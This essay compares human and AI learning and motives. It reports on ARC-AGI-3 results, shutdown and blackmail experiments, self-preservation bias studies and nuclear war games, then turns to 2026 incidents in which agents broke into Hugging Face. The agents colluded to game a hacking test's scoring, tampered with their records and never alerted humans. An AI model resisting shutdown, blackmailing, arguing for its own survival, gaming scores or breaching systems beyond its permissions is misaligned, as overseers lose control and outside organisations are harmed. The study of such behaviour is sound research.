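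If a fairly efficient person completes a level in *h* moves and the AI takes *a* moves, the AI's score for that level is (*h*/*a*)². An AI that takes 100 moves where the person took 10 gets 1%. The score is capped so that one lucky shortcut doesn't dominate the result. Later levels count for more because they combine ideas from earlier ones.

Ten people tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. Some people can therefore solve each game, but a typical person may not be able to solve them all.

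In March 2026, the best AI system, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. In games with five levels, a player that completed only the easy first level of each game at human speed would have scored 6.7%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports a score of 99.9% with a different harness. The standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it has chosen to keep, while the second also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next.

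OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. When OpenAI let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its earlier reasoning, the model solved all six levels. People playing a game can usually remember what they were thinking, so letting the model do the same may make the comparison fairer. But if a score can rise this much without any change to the model, a low score may reflect the test's set-up more than the model's ability to learn.

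Astra's success is strong evidence that language models can learn the rules of an unfamiliar game. It doesn't settle whether they learn as people do, partly because the test counts only moves, so a player can do any amount of calculation between them without losing points. Astra's run with the standard harness cost about $26,000, or roughly $475 for each of the 55 games, while the Foundation paid its human players roughly $13 to $21 per game. Price is a crude measure of computation, but two players with the same score may have done very different amounts or kinds of work.

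ARC Prize reports that Astra described the games as sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them, which is a clue to how it played. People also form ideas about the rules, but many probably rely more on what they see, and few would invent a notation for a game that takes eight minutes. Both Astra and people build a model of the game and use it to plan, but the details of how they do so could be very different.

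Training on similar tasks could also close the gap. The designers think that developers' systems had learned from large numbers of puzzles like those in the test's two earlier versions, either by accident or on purpose. For example, Google's Gemini 3 worked out one of those puzzles using the test's code for colours, in which 3 means green, although nobody had told it the code. The hidden games in ARC-AGI-3 are deliberately unlike the public ones, which makes such training harder but doesn't rule it out.

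### Data, uneven skill and strange mistakes

Astra needed few moves to learn a new game, but only after an enormous amount of training. A child learns to speak from something like 100 million words, while developers train leading models on many thousands of times as many. Evolution also prepared the child's brain, and nobody knows how much text that preparation is equivalent to. Even so, people seem to need far less data than models to become good learners, however the two compare on a new game. This makes it less likely that people and models learn language in the same way.

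AI systems' skills are also uneven in ways that are hard to predict from human ability. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 by itself scored 0% on a version of one game, but 97.1% with a harness that researchers at Duke University had designed. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. The paper, which came out before Astra, argues that AI reasoning depends on knowledge of the subject and that human reasoning does not. That contrast seems too sharp. Most people can easily check whether anyone in a bar is drinking under age, but struggle with a puzzle about letters and numbers that has the same logical form. People's skills are uneven too, though usually for reasons that other people can guess.

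Some AI mistakes have no obvious human counterpart. One model, for example, could count 30 letters but not 29. Other mistakes seem strange but are ones people also make. Liu and Ding mention language models that learned to choose "all of the above" in reading tests because it is often the right answer, and then chose it when it was wrong, as many students have done.

The reasoning that a model writes out is not a reliable guide to its method either. Claude, for example, gave a false account of how it did addition. People also explain their own choices wrongly. In an experiment that the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right. They praised its quality, and almost none believed that its position had affected them. So a false explanation doesn't distinguish a model from a person, and researchers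 need to compare their methods without relying on either's explanations.

### How to test for a shared process

One way to test whether an AI system and a person use the same method is to find tasks on which different methods lead to different mistakes. Someone who adds 36 and 59 by the school method and forgets to carry gets 85. They can't make that mistake with 36 and 53, because there is nothing to carry. A system that combines a rough estimate with an exact last digit, as Claude did, could be off by ten in either sum if its estimate is poor. With enough sums, some that need carrying and some that don't, researchers could tell the methods apart even if both were right 99% of the time. Leading models rarely get such small sums wrong, so researchers would have to use longer numbers.

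The number of shared mistakes is informative too. Suppose a model and a person each answer 90 out of 100 questions correctly. If their mistakes are unrelated, we should expect them to have about one in common (0.1 × 0.1 × 100). If they have seven in common, the mistakes are probably related. The model and the person may use a similar method, or some questions may be hard for everyone. A language model may also have picked up a mistake from human writing, such as the common claim that Napoleon was unusually short. We would learn nothing about how the model reasons from a mistake like that.

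New tasks and other kinds of response are therefore important, and Centaur does fairly well on them. Its uncertainty about a choice helped predict how long people took to make it, although its training data did not include their response times. A statistical model based on Centaur accounted for 87% of the variation in these times, compared with 77% for one based on the specialised models. In a study of economic games, people were worse at predicting an artificial agent than at predicting other people. Centaur had the same weakness, and was right 64% of the time about people but only 35% about the agent. However, a model that uses information as people do should also lose its advantage when that information is removed, and Liu and Ding showed that Centaur often keeps its advantage.

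Researchers could try something similar with Astra using the existing games. The Foundation has recordings of people's attempts, so researchers could check whether Astra gets stuck at the same points and tries the same wrong ideas first. They could also change a rule halfway through a game. A person who has learned that red squares are safe will probably keep trusting them for a few moves after they become dangerous. If Astra made the same mistake and took about as long to recover, that would be better evidence that it learns like a person than a perfect score would be.

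## Experiments on AI systems' motives under threat and in conflict

Puzzle games reveal little about an AI system's motives because they give it little reason to misbehave. In other experiments, researchers have told AI systems that someone is about to switch them off or replace them, or have put them in charge of nuclear powers in a crisis. Many of the systems responded with threats, disobedience or nuclear strikes, all inside a simulation or a test. Much of this looks human, but the same behaviour can have very different causes.

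### Three explanations and what they predict

One possible cause is *imitation*. People often write about employees who fight for their jobs and machines that resist being shut down, and a model trained on this writing may reproduce the same behavior. Another is *task reasoning*, in which the model infers that it can't finish its task if it is shut down. This is a small-scale example of instrumental convergence. A third is *learned pursuit of reward*, in which reinforcement learning has left the model with a habit of doing whatever earned high scores in training, such as getting past obstacles, even when this no longer serves the user.

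If imitation is the main cause, human behaviour, real and fictional, should be a fairly good guide to what these systems will do. Otherwise we would do better to study their tasks and their training. All three could operate at once, but they make different predictions about what happens when researchers change an experiment:

| Change to the experiment | Imitation | Task reasoning | Learned pursuit of reward |
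|---|---|---|---|
| Give the model a different role in the same situation | Behaviour changes to suit the new character | Little change if the task is the same | Little change if the task looks the same |
| Make the shutdown compatible with the task | Some resistance remains, especially in a dramatic story | Resistance stops | Resistance may continue out of habit |
| Say clearly that allowing the shutdown matters more than finishing | Depends on how obedient the character is | Resistance stops | Resistance may continue out of habit |
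| Add reinforcement learning on tasks with automatic checks | Little change | More resistance, if the model plans better | More resistance |

### Blackmail

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes the best-known experiment, which Lynch and colleagues (2025) ran at Anthropic. Claude 4 had access to fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

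The researchers tested 16 leading models from several companies. In a commentary first published by Lawfare, Salib reports that essentially all of them were willing to attempt blackmail, corporate espionage or even murder in a simulation to avoid shutdown or replacement. The result is therefore not specific to one company's training. But it doesn't show how often each model did these things, and a model that blackmails once in a hundred runs is very different from one that does so every time. The study also had no human comparison group, so we don't know how many people would send the blackmail threat if they played the same game.

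All three explanations fit. Thriller readers would expect blackmail in a story that contains an affair and a deadline, so a model that continues stories might predict it too. The shutdown would also have stopped Claude from working after 5 p.m., so it might have acted to keep working. And in training problems, the information in the prompt is usually relevant, so a model might learn to use whatever it finds. Adding a dull way to delay the shutdown, such as a form for rescheduling maintenance, could help separate imitation from the other two explanations. A model that was only trying to keep working should be willing to fill in the form.

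*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) favours task reasoning as the explanation. It argues that a system that pursues goals competently, understands its situation and has access to tools can behave as if it wanted to survive, even if no one designed it to. It adds that Anthropic had not observed this kind of blackmail in practice, and that none of the findings demonstrates a survival drive like an animal's.

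### Refusing to shut down

The shutdown experiments are less dramatic and easier to interpret. Thorstad describes one in which Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research asked thirteen leading models to solve a list of maths problems. Partway through, the models received notice that their next request for a problem would trigger a shutdown. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it answered later problems anyway. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

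Thorstad finds this unsurprising, because the models had a task and no reason to think the shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. The effects of clearer instructions are more informative. When the user told the models to comply with shutdown requests, the rate of resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when told to comply even if this interfered with the task, and 2% of the time when told that shutdown took priority over everything else.

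Palisade's researchers thought a drive to complete the task was a more likely explanation than a will to live, according to the news site ScienceAlert. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* reports that they also suggested this drive might come partly from reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding. If so, it would be a case of learned pursuit of reward.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), at Google DeepMind, then repeated the test with three leading models and a clearer version of the strongest instruction. In one variation, they explained that the model could allow the shutdown by continuing to ask for the next problem. In another, they told the model that it was being shut down permanently because a more capable system would replace it. Resistance disappeared in both cases, so ScienceAlert's remark that no one knows how to stop such systems seems too strong.

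The result with the reason is more interesting because the reason made the threat worse. A model that wanted to survive should have resisted more, and so should one imitating a frightened person or a rebellious machine. Task reasoning explains the result well. The models had two instructions that seemed to conflict, and they followed the one about shutdown once they understood what it required and why. Whether learned pursuit of reward played a part is less clear. Grok 4's 72% after a plain instruction could come from a stubborn habit or from misreading the instruction. Researchers would need to run the same test on one model at several stages of its reinforcement learning to find out.

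These experiments give some support to both sides of the dispute between Russell and LeCun. In the original version, the models behaved like Russell's coffee robot, which resists shutdown because it has a task to finish. Adding a sentence or two of clarification stopped them, which is closer to LeCun's view that sensible designers can avoid the problem.

Thorstad adds that the models in this test could not have caused any serious harm, that this is a single study of a single task, and that most of the remaining resistance came from Grok 4. He thinks the results for the other twelve models might well count as evidence against widespread resistance to shutdown. This seems right for the models in the study, although someone still has to think of the right instruction in advance. Even a 2% rate, which is low in an experiment, would produce many cases a day in a product that receives thousands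 of such requests daily.

### Accepting a better replacement

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on scenarios in which an AI system might be replaced. For example, a company might use a system that scores 80% on some tests when a new one scores 81%. The researchers asked each model whether the company should switch, first telling it that it was the old system and then that it was the new one, with the same scores both times. The *self-preservation rate* is the share of 1,000 such scenarios in which the model recommended keeping the old system when it was the old system, but replacing it when it was the new one.

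Thirteen of the 23 models had a rate above 40%. GPT-5.2 scored 61% and a fast version of Grok 4 scored 78%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 3.5%. A model that tossed a coin each time would vote for itself in both roles 25% of the time, but it would also vote against itself in both roles 25% of the time. The tested models almost never did the latter, so their bias is not just noise. They often invented drawbacks to switching when they played the old system, and dismissed those same drawbacks when they played the new one.

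The models may only have been playing their assigned roles rather than showing an instinct for survival, so the researchers also asked them to decide as a neutral outsider. Recommendations made in the new system's role mostly matched the outsider's, but in the most biased models, those made in the old system's role did not. This suggests that the bias comes mainly from the old system's reluctance to be replaced. The check is not conclusive, because the new system was always better on average, so a model arguing for it had less need to distort anything.

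Thinking for longer made the models less biased. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b scored 70% when set to reason briefly and 38% when set to reason at length. If the bias came from task reasoning, and replacement really threatened one of the model's goals, longer thinking should have increased the bias, because the model would be better at noticing the threat. Imitation fits better, because the model may start to answer like an employee whose job is at risk and then correct itself when it works through the figures. A version of the Chinese model Qwen3-30B with extra reinforcement learning for reasoning scored 33%, compared with 77% for the ordinary version. So reinforcement learning doesn't always make a model cling to its position, although these two versions also differ in how long they think.

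Reasoning may lower a model's score by making it more likely to realise that it is being tested. When the researchers told the reasoning version of Qwen that it was being evaluated, its score fell from 33% to 20%, while the ordinary version's hardly changed. A low score can also mislead when a model is too willing to be replaced. In a version of the test with real product names and published results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to let nearly any rival replace it, including some with worse results. Migliarini and colleagues suggest that its training may have made it too deferential.

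The same version of the test produced something like company loyalty. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted replacement by Gemini 3 Pro 89% of the time, but by Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 27% of the time, although Claude had the stronger results. People are often loyal to their employers too, but the researchers could not tell whether the models had learned this from human writing or whether developers had trained it into them. They also did not test people, though a manager deciding whether to replace himself would probably cite switching costs as well.

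### Learning to argue for one's own survival

Two other studies concern imitation more directly. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), researchers trained models on replies in which an AI treats its own continued operation as worth preserving. When asked whether it was alive, for example, the AI said that it was not biologically alive, but that shutting it down would lose unfinished work and everything it had learned about its users. In another set of replies, the AI also recommended keeping the system running, but expressed no personal stake in it.

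The researchers then tested the models in 36 new scenarios, in which another AI talked to them for up to eight turns and a judge scored their self-preserving behaviour from 1 to 10. The replies with a personal stake had the strongest effect. One conversation that scored 8 contained a clear plea to be kept, but no refusal or deception. So a model can learn to plead for its existence from text alone, with no task to protect and no reward for surviving, but these results don't show whether it would also blackmail anyone.

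*How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) reports that longer prompts increased self-preservation language in 10 of 12 models, and that prompts with tighter constraints suppressed it in most. It concludes that the models were recombining traces of what people write about survival. That may be true, but the results also fit the other two explanations, and the study measured what models wrote rather than what they did.

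### Whether models have stable preferences

If a model has motives of its own, it should want roughly the same things from one situation to the next. *Utility Engineering* (2025) claims that models increasingly do. The researchers gave models many choices between outcomes and checked whether the answers fitted a *utility function*, which assigns each outcome a number so that the model always prefers the outcome with the higher number. No such function exists for someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to milk, and milk to tea.

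A stricter test uses gambles. If a model values one outcome at 10 and another at 0, it should value an even chance of each at 5, and so prefer the gamble to a guaranteed outcome worth 4. The researchers found that more capable models have more coherent preferences in this sense. They concluded that models are developing value systems, and that changing a model's outward behaviour may not be enough to control those values.

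A model with stable motives would give coherent answers, but coherent answers could have other causes. The trend could also arise if more capable models were simply better at playing one character, just as a better novelist makes fewer mistakes about a character's tastes.

Preferences that are coherent under one wording can also change under another. Migliarini and colleagues found that the ordinary version of Qwen3-30B had a self-preservation rate of 81% when they mentioned a competitor and 68% when they called the new system a fine-tuned version of the old one. When they told it to put the company's interests before its own, the rate was 48%. The difference between the first two rates could reflect stable preferences, since giving way to a rival and giving way to a later version of oneself are different outcomes. That explanation doesn't cover the sentence about an evaluation, which changed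 the reasoning version's choices without changing either system. Anthropic's emotion vectors likewise shifted Claude's preferences, though the activities on offer stayed the same.

### Simulated wars

A model that argues to keep its job may still be reluctant to start a war. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, both sides secretly chose from 30 actions ranging from total surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced their intentions, and could lie. The game occasionally replaced a move with a more violent one to represent an accident.

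At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. Claude did so in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when accidents made its moves more severe than it had intended. No model chose any of the eight options that involved giving ground, even when losing badly.

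GPT-5.2 was much more aggressive when it faced a deadline. In games without one, it used tactical weapons 17% of the time and lost every game. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won 75%. Even when it launched nuclear strikes, it said they were limited to military targets. Payne suspects that training on human ratings had taught it restraint, which it abandoned when defeat seemed certain. If so, learned pursuit of reward would explain its restraint rather than its aggression.

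Task reasoning is the best explanation of the change, because the model and its training stayed the same while the consequences of waiting changed. Payne concedes that the scenarios with deadlines also had different stories, so the deadline may not have been the only cause. Imitation probably matters too. The game gave the leaders personalities, including one fond of risk, and the models often referred to these when explaining an attack. Claude once justified a nuclear threat by citing its role as the aggressor and the game's warning that the opportunity might not come again. Payne also mentions that the models' training data includes a large Cold War literature that treats tactical nuclear weapons as usable.

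Payne calls these rates remarkably high by historical standards, since no country has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945. But real leaders knew that people would die, so the proper comparison is with people playing the same sort of game. Payne had no human players. An earlier war game described in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) also used only models. Eight AI agents ran eight countries for 14 simulated days, and all five models tested were prone to sudden escalation.

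### Whether models escalate more than people

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 214 national-security experts play a game in which 48 teams advised the US president in a fictional crisis with China near Taiwan. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game by simulating teams of experts. The researchers compared how often the people and the models chose each of the 21 possible actions.

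GPT-3.5 did not differ significantly from the experts on 16 of the actions, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. In the first half of the game, all three were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired on, which is the cautious choice, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let a new AI weapon choose targets. In the second half, all three were more likely to increase weapons production, but there was otherwise no clear pattern. Lamparth and colleagues' results are mixed, and they say only that the models *can* be more aggressive than people, though Payne summarises the study as finding that the models were significantly more aggressive.

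The simulated teams also discussed their decisions in what the researchers call "farcical harmony", and whether the model had to simulate pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. This counts against a simple version of imitation, because a model playing those characters should have made the sociopaths more warlike. However, all three models are old, and current ones may be better at playing characters.

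*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ChatGPT 5.2, with groups of students at American universities. The students had played four simulated crises, such as a dispute over Greenland, and the models received the same briefings and options. In the first round, the models made the same choice as the students between 25% and 54% of the time. In the second, this fell to between 16% and 33%, which is little or no better than chance. Each decision had three to six options, so random choices would match the students' 17% to 33% of the time.

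The students and the models all became more aggressive in the second round. Claude and Gemini increased the severity of their actions most, ChatGPT stayed comparatively stable, and the students fell in between. The models nearly always explained their choices in terms of stability and cooperation, whatever they had chosen. Based on these two comparisons, models seem to choose differently from people, with some escalating more and others less. Neither comparison used Payne's game, so we can't tell whether people would have spared those cities.

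Lamparth and colleagues also mention older military experiments that replaced human players with computer programs. The programs played more rationally than people but used nuclear weapons more often. They were not language models, so they could hardly have been imitating characters in human writing. A system trying to win a game may use nuclear weapons simply because the rules penalize their use only lightly.

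### The comparison with ape language

In the 1960s and 1970s, several researchers believed they had taught apes to use human language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped his own chimpanzee, Nim, would one day interpret for wild ones. Then he recorded Nim's conversations and studied the recordings. He found that the trainers had been prompting the right signs without realising it, and that Nim's longest sequence, of 16 signs, mostly repeated his demand for an orange.

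*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) argues that research on AI *scheming*, the secret and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, is making the same mistakes. The paper comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. In its view, researchers rely too much on striking anecdotes, often lack proper control conditions, rarely say what a more mundane explanation would be, and describe what models do in words that already imply beliefs and desires. In one experiment, researchers told a model to achieve its goal at all costs, adding that nothing else mattered, and then reported that it was willing to disable a safeguard to do so. It is hard to tell whether such a model has a goal of its own or is following instructions, just as it was hard to tell whether Nim was talking or copying his trainer.

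Summerfield and colleagues accept that training can produce unwanted goals and that models can learn schemes from human writing. They do not rule out scheming, and they want better experiments because they take the risk seriously.

Some of the research meets their standard better than the rest. Palisade's researchers proposed a drive to finish the task, rather than a fear of death, as the explanation for their results. The DeepMind team tested whether unclear instructions could explain the behavior, and Migliarini and colleagues added a neutral outsider as a control. Unlike a chimpanzee that only seems to use grammar and so can't hold a conversation, an AI agent that is only playing a part can still send a blackmail message. The criticism therefore weakens claims about what models want more than claims about what they might do.

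In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated 19 studies on whether each measured what it claimed to, covered enough of it, and had results likely to hold outside the laboratory. They judged the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible", meaning that it exists but has serious flaws, not that the danger is unlikely. The evidence for strategic deception got the same rating, because a model might only be following a pattern in an artificial prompt. They chose the studies partly for their influence, so striking results were probably over-represented.

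None of the 19 studies did well on whether its findings would hold in real use. Uuk and colleagues doubt that better experiments can entirely solve this problem, since no responsible researcher would give a system a real chance to escape or a real person to blackmail. The models tested were also from mid-2025 or earlier.

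## What AI agents have done outside the laboratory

In 2026, AI agents reached the systems of real organisations without permission several times, mostly while developers were testing the agents' hacking ability. These agents were less likely to be acting out a story than those in the blackmail experiment, where researchers had written a plot. However, the incidents had no planned control condition, and investigators had to work out the causes afterwards.

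### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The most detailed account of their behaviour is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and studied the records of about 1,300 agents, including the agents' private reasoning. OpenAI also published a technical report in August.

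The agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each had to attack a practice program through one particular flaw and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The instructions ruled out any other method. Many of the tasks were impossible because the flaw did not lead to the flag. The test's designers put the share of such tasks at 30–40%, and OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model.

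OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep apart. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help where other agents could read it. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting on this improvised message board. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. Submitting it would have earned full marks, because OpenAI checked nothing else. But the agents had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they inferred that OpenAI would also check the record of their work and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. They called an agent that had already seen its flag "poisoned". To fool this nonexistent second check, hundreds of them tried to swap the practice programs for easier ones, alter their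 own records and interfere with the scoring.

Some agents hoped to find past attempts at the test on Hugging Face, which might show how the scoring worked. When one of them got into the company's servers on 11 July, hundreds of others stopped working on their projects and joined in. About 700 agents took part. According to OpenAI, they ran commands on 41 of the company's production servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Many of the agents stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. The agents never found a general way to beat the scoring during the period METR studied.

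### What the agents were after

METR used AI to classify the reasons that 100 agents gave in their private reasoning when they joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scoring, or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Gaining shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
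| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the practice program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 of the agents seemed mainly to want to understand the scoring, and about 30 to find solutions or records. METR did not have time to check these classifications in detail. OpenAI's report puts more weight on the search for solutions, but in both accounts the agents wanted a passing score.

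OpenAI traces this motive partly to training. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It got hold of the original, copied it and earned the reward. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, though the website offered no way to do so. It took control of the computer, changed the time and earned the reward. The main model in the attack was an unreleased one that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent. OpenAI found that both cheating and this kind of tampering became more common over the training runs behind that model. Of the three rival explanations for misbehaviour in the laboratory, this evidence most clearly supports learned pursuit of reward.

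Task reasoning probably mattered too. Tasks that no model had ever solved made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. If the agents had cheated only out of habit, we would expect more of them to have come to the board with solvable tasks. Part of the difference could arise because an agent that solves its task quickly has less time to come across the board.

Two thirds of the 100 agents sought infrastructure or credentials in general, and METR found that many had no clear idea how the attack would help them. This fits instrumental convergence, but a habit of taking whatever might help would produce the same behavior.

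After the incident, OpenAI ran ExploitGym again with the instructions and software from the customer version of ChatGPT, and found that the tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. OpenAI has an interest in this result, and calls such experiments preliminary. The shutdown experiments also showed that better instructions can make a large difference, but the agents in July already had an instruction to use only the intended flaw, and they spent days looking for ways around it.

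### How far the agents behaved like a human group

The agents divided up the work much as people would. A few coordinators handed out assignments, and while one of them was active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board. The agents invented mailboxes, rules about who could change shared files, and a procedure for vetoing plans. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. The rules worked unevenly. When the owner of a shared file went silent, one agent looked up how long agents had waited in an earlier case, announced a countdown, and only then stepped in. Another agent announced a risky plan and gave everyone about 40 seconds to object.

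The agents also put pressure on each other. Some experiments were likely to ruin the run of any agent that carried them out, so recruiters looked for volunteers that were poisoned or had little computing budget left. One agent promised to take part, then tried to put it off for two hours. A recruiter told the agent that it was poisoned and had nothing to lose, that the result would help hundreds of others, and that it should keep its word. The agent wrote that its gut was against throwing away its remaining budget, but that "continuity and fairness says go". It seems to have agreed, though METR could not confirm that it ran the experiment.

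This sounds like a soldier volunteering for a dangerous mission, and the agent may have learned the language from stories about people who did. The agent gave up less than a soldier would, because an agent's run ends anyway when it submits its answer, and a poisoned agent believed it had already failed. An agent that cared mainly about its score had little reason to refuse, though one with a strong will to live should have been harder to persuade.

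Many of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. METR found one that refused to take part. Another avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines, but otherwise carried on. A third asked the board whether it could email the researcher who owned a private dataset to ask for access. Another agent vetoed this because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the third agent obeyed. The agent that vetoed the email was apparently the same one that had first found a way into Hugging Face's servers.

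Such doubts rarely changed what an agent did. One noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." People in corrupt offices talk themselves into wrongdoing in much the same way, but in a large human conspiracy, somebody often tells an outsider. METR found at most six agents that considered alerting a human. None did, and one decided that reporting what it had seen was not its task.

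In other ways the group was unlike a human one. When the attack began, 533 agents were already using the board, and more than 90% of them joined the attack, most of them quickly. METR noticed no free-riding, although in a human group of that size some members would probably leave the work to others. The agent that started the board gave its notes to a newcomer about ten hours later, because the newcomer had the same task and a larger budget. Nothing in the reasoning METR quotes suggests that the first agent minded losing its position.

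A simple explanation is that about 95% of the agents were copies of one model, which OpenAI had trained to work with other agents. Being copies may also be why they understood messages that seem far too short to make sense. We can therefore learn something from this case about how copies of an unbounded agent might work together, although even here OpenAI made the copies, not an agent.

### Other incidents

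Other cases from 2026 are weaker evidence about motives than the Hugging Face attack. In July, *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations. *Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls, Experts Say* (Simmons, 2026) reported that Anthropic blamed failures in the testing environment. In some of the year's incidents, testers had told the models that they were in a simulation but had mistakenly left a route to the internet open (TechRadar, *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*). An agent that thinks it is attacking a practice target may not be willing to attack a real one.

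A case from October suggests the opposite. andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian article based on a BleepingComputer report, describes an experiment by the research company Trajectory Labs. The company asked agents for the official answers to nonexistent problems, supposedly from a mathematics test belonging to the research organisation Epoch AI. About 40 agents began probing Epoch's real website. In three hours they tried more than 200 times to reach its grading records, and some posed as Epoch staff. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents recognised the copy and went back to the real one.

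Trajectory Labs says the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, though Epoch could not confirm this. If they did, an impossible task led to similar behaviour in another company's model. Nobody had told these agents to hack or impersonate anyone, but their instructions included repeated orders never to stop or give up. Summerfield and colleagues' objection therefore applies, because it is hard to tell an agent's own persistence from obedience to an order to persist.

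### How often agents misbehave

People use AI agents for an enormous amount of ordinary work, and almost none of it makes the news. In September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. We can't turn this count into a rate without knowing how many tasks the agents did. Thirty thousand incidents would be 3% of a million tasks, but 0.0003% of ten billion. Some of the incidents may also turn out to be harmless.

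Tests provide rates, but under unusual conditions. Cross (2026) reports in *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* that agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8%, in a study by the UK AI Security Institute. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI launched at least about 20,000 agents, so no more than about 6% of them used the message board. Yet nearly all the agents already on the board joined the attack. The overall rate was low mostly because few agents found the board, so it would be a poor guide to what the others would have done there. Customers also set impossible tasks by mistake, though they rarely give an agent days to work on one.

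Counts of incidents can be too low or too high. In late June, OpenAI's staff traced an alert to ExploitGym agents that were using an earlier message board, and advised that the test need not stop. If Hugging Face had not noticed an intruder in July, the public might have heard much less about it. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that people blamed AI for disruption at several American companies and the aviation regulator in November. Investigations pointed to ordinary causes such as a software bug and the installation of a router.

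METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. METR wants companies to log all such cases systematically and to investigate the motives behind the worst ones. If the logs also recorded how much work the agents did, researchers could estimate how often these incidents occur relative to that work.

### Whether any agent acted out of malice

None of these accounts describes an agent that acted from hatred, revenge or love of domination. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Among the agents METR studied, the closest thing to anger was frustration when somebody overwrote a shared file. At least a fifth of these agents showed an interest in tampering with their own records, but in the reasoning METR saw, the aim was always to fool the automatic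 scorer. The agents rarely considered how to hide from people.

The incident supports both Zador and LeCun's claim that machines need not have a drive to dominate and Russell's reply that they can do harm without one. The motive is easy to understand, as Carlsmith would expect, but it is not quite human. Students who cheat usually want a good mark for what it will get them, whereas these agents seem to have wanted the mark itself. Byrnes could cite the attack as an example of what reward does to an agent, although a completely ruthless agent would not have vetoed that email. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote on her blog Planned Obsolescence that the incident was a major warning shot.

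The evidence about motives has serious gaps. METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, though copies of the same model made up about 5% of the attackers. The model tended to adopt the point of view of the agents in the records, and METR could not rule out that it had lied. METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse. METR also had no access to the main model, so it couldn't rerun the test with different instructions, as researchers did in the shutdown experiments.

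The agents' written reasoning may also be incomplete or otherwise unreliable. But it is more trustworthy than an excuse given afterwards, because the agents wrote it while they worked, and much of it was incriminating, so they were probably not making it look better for a reader.

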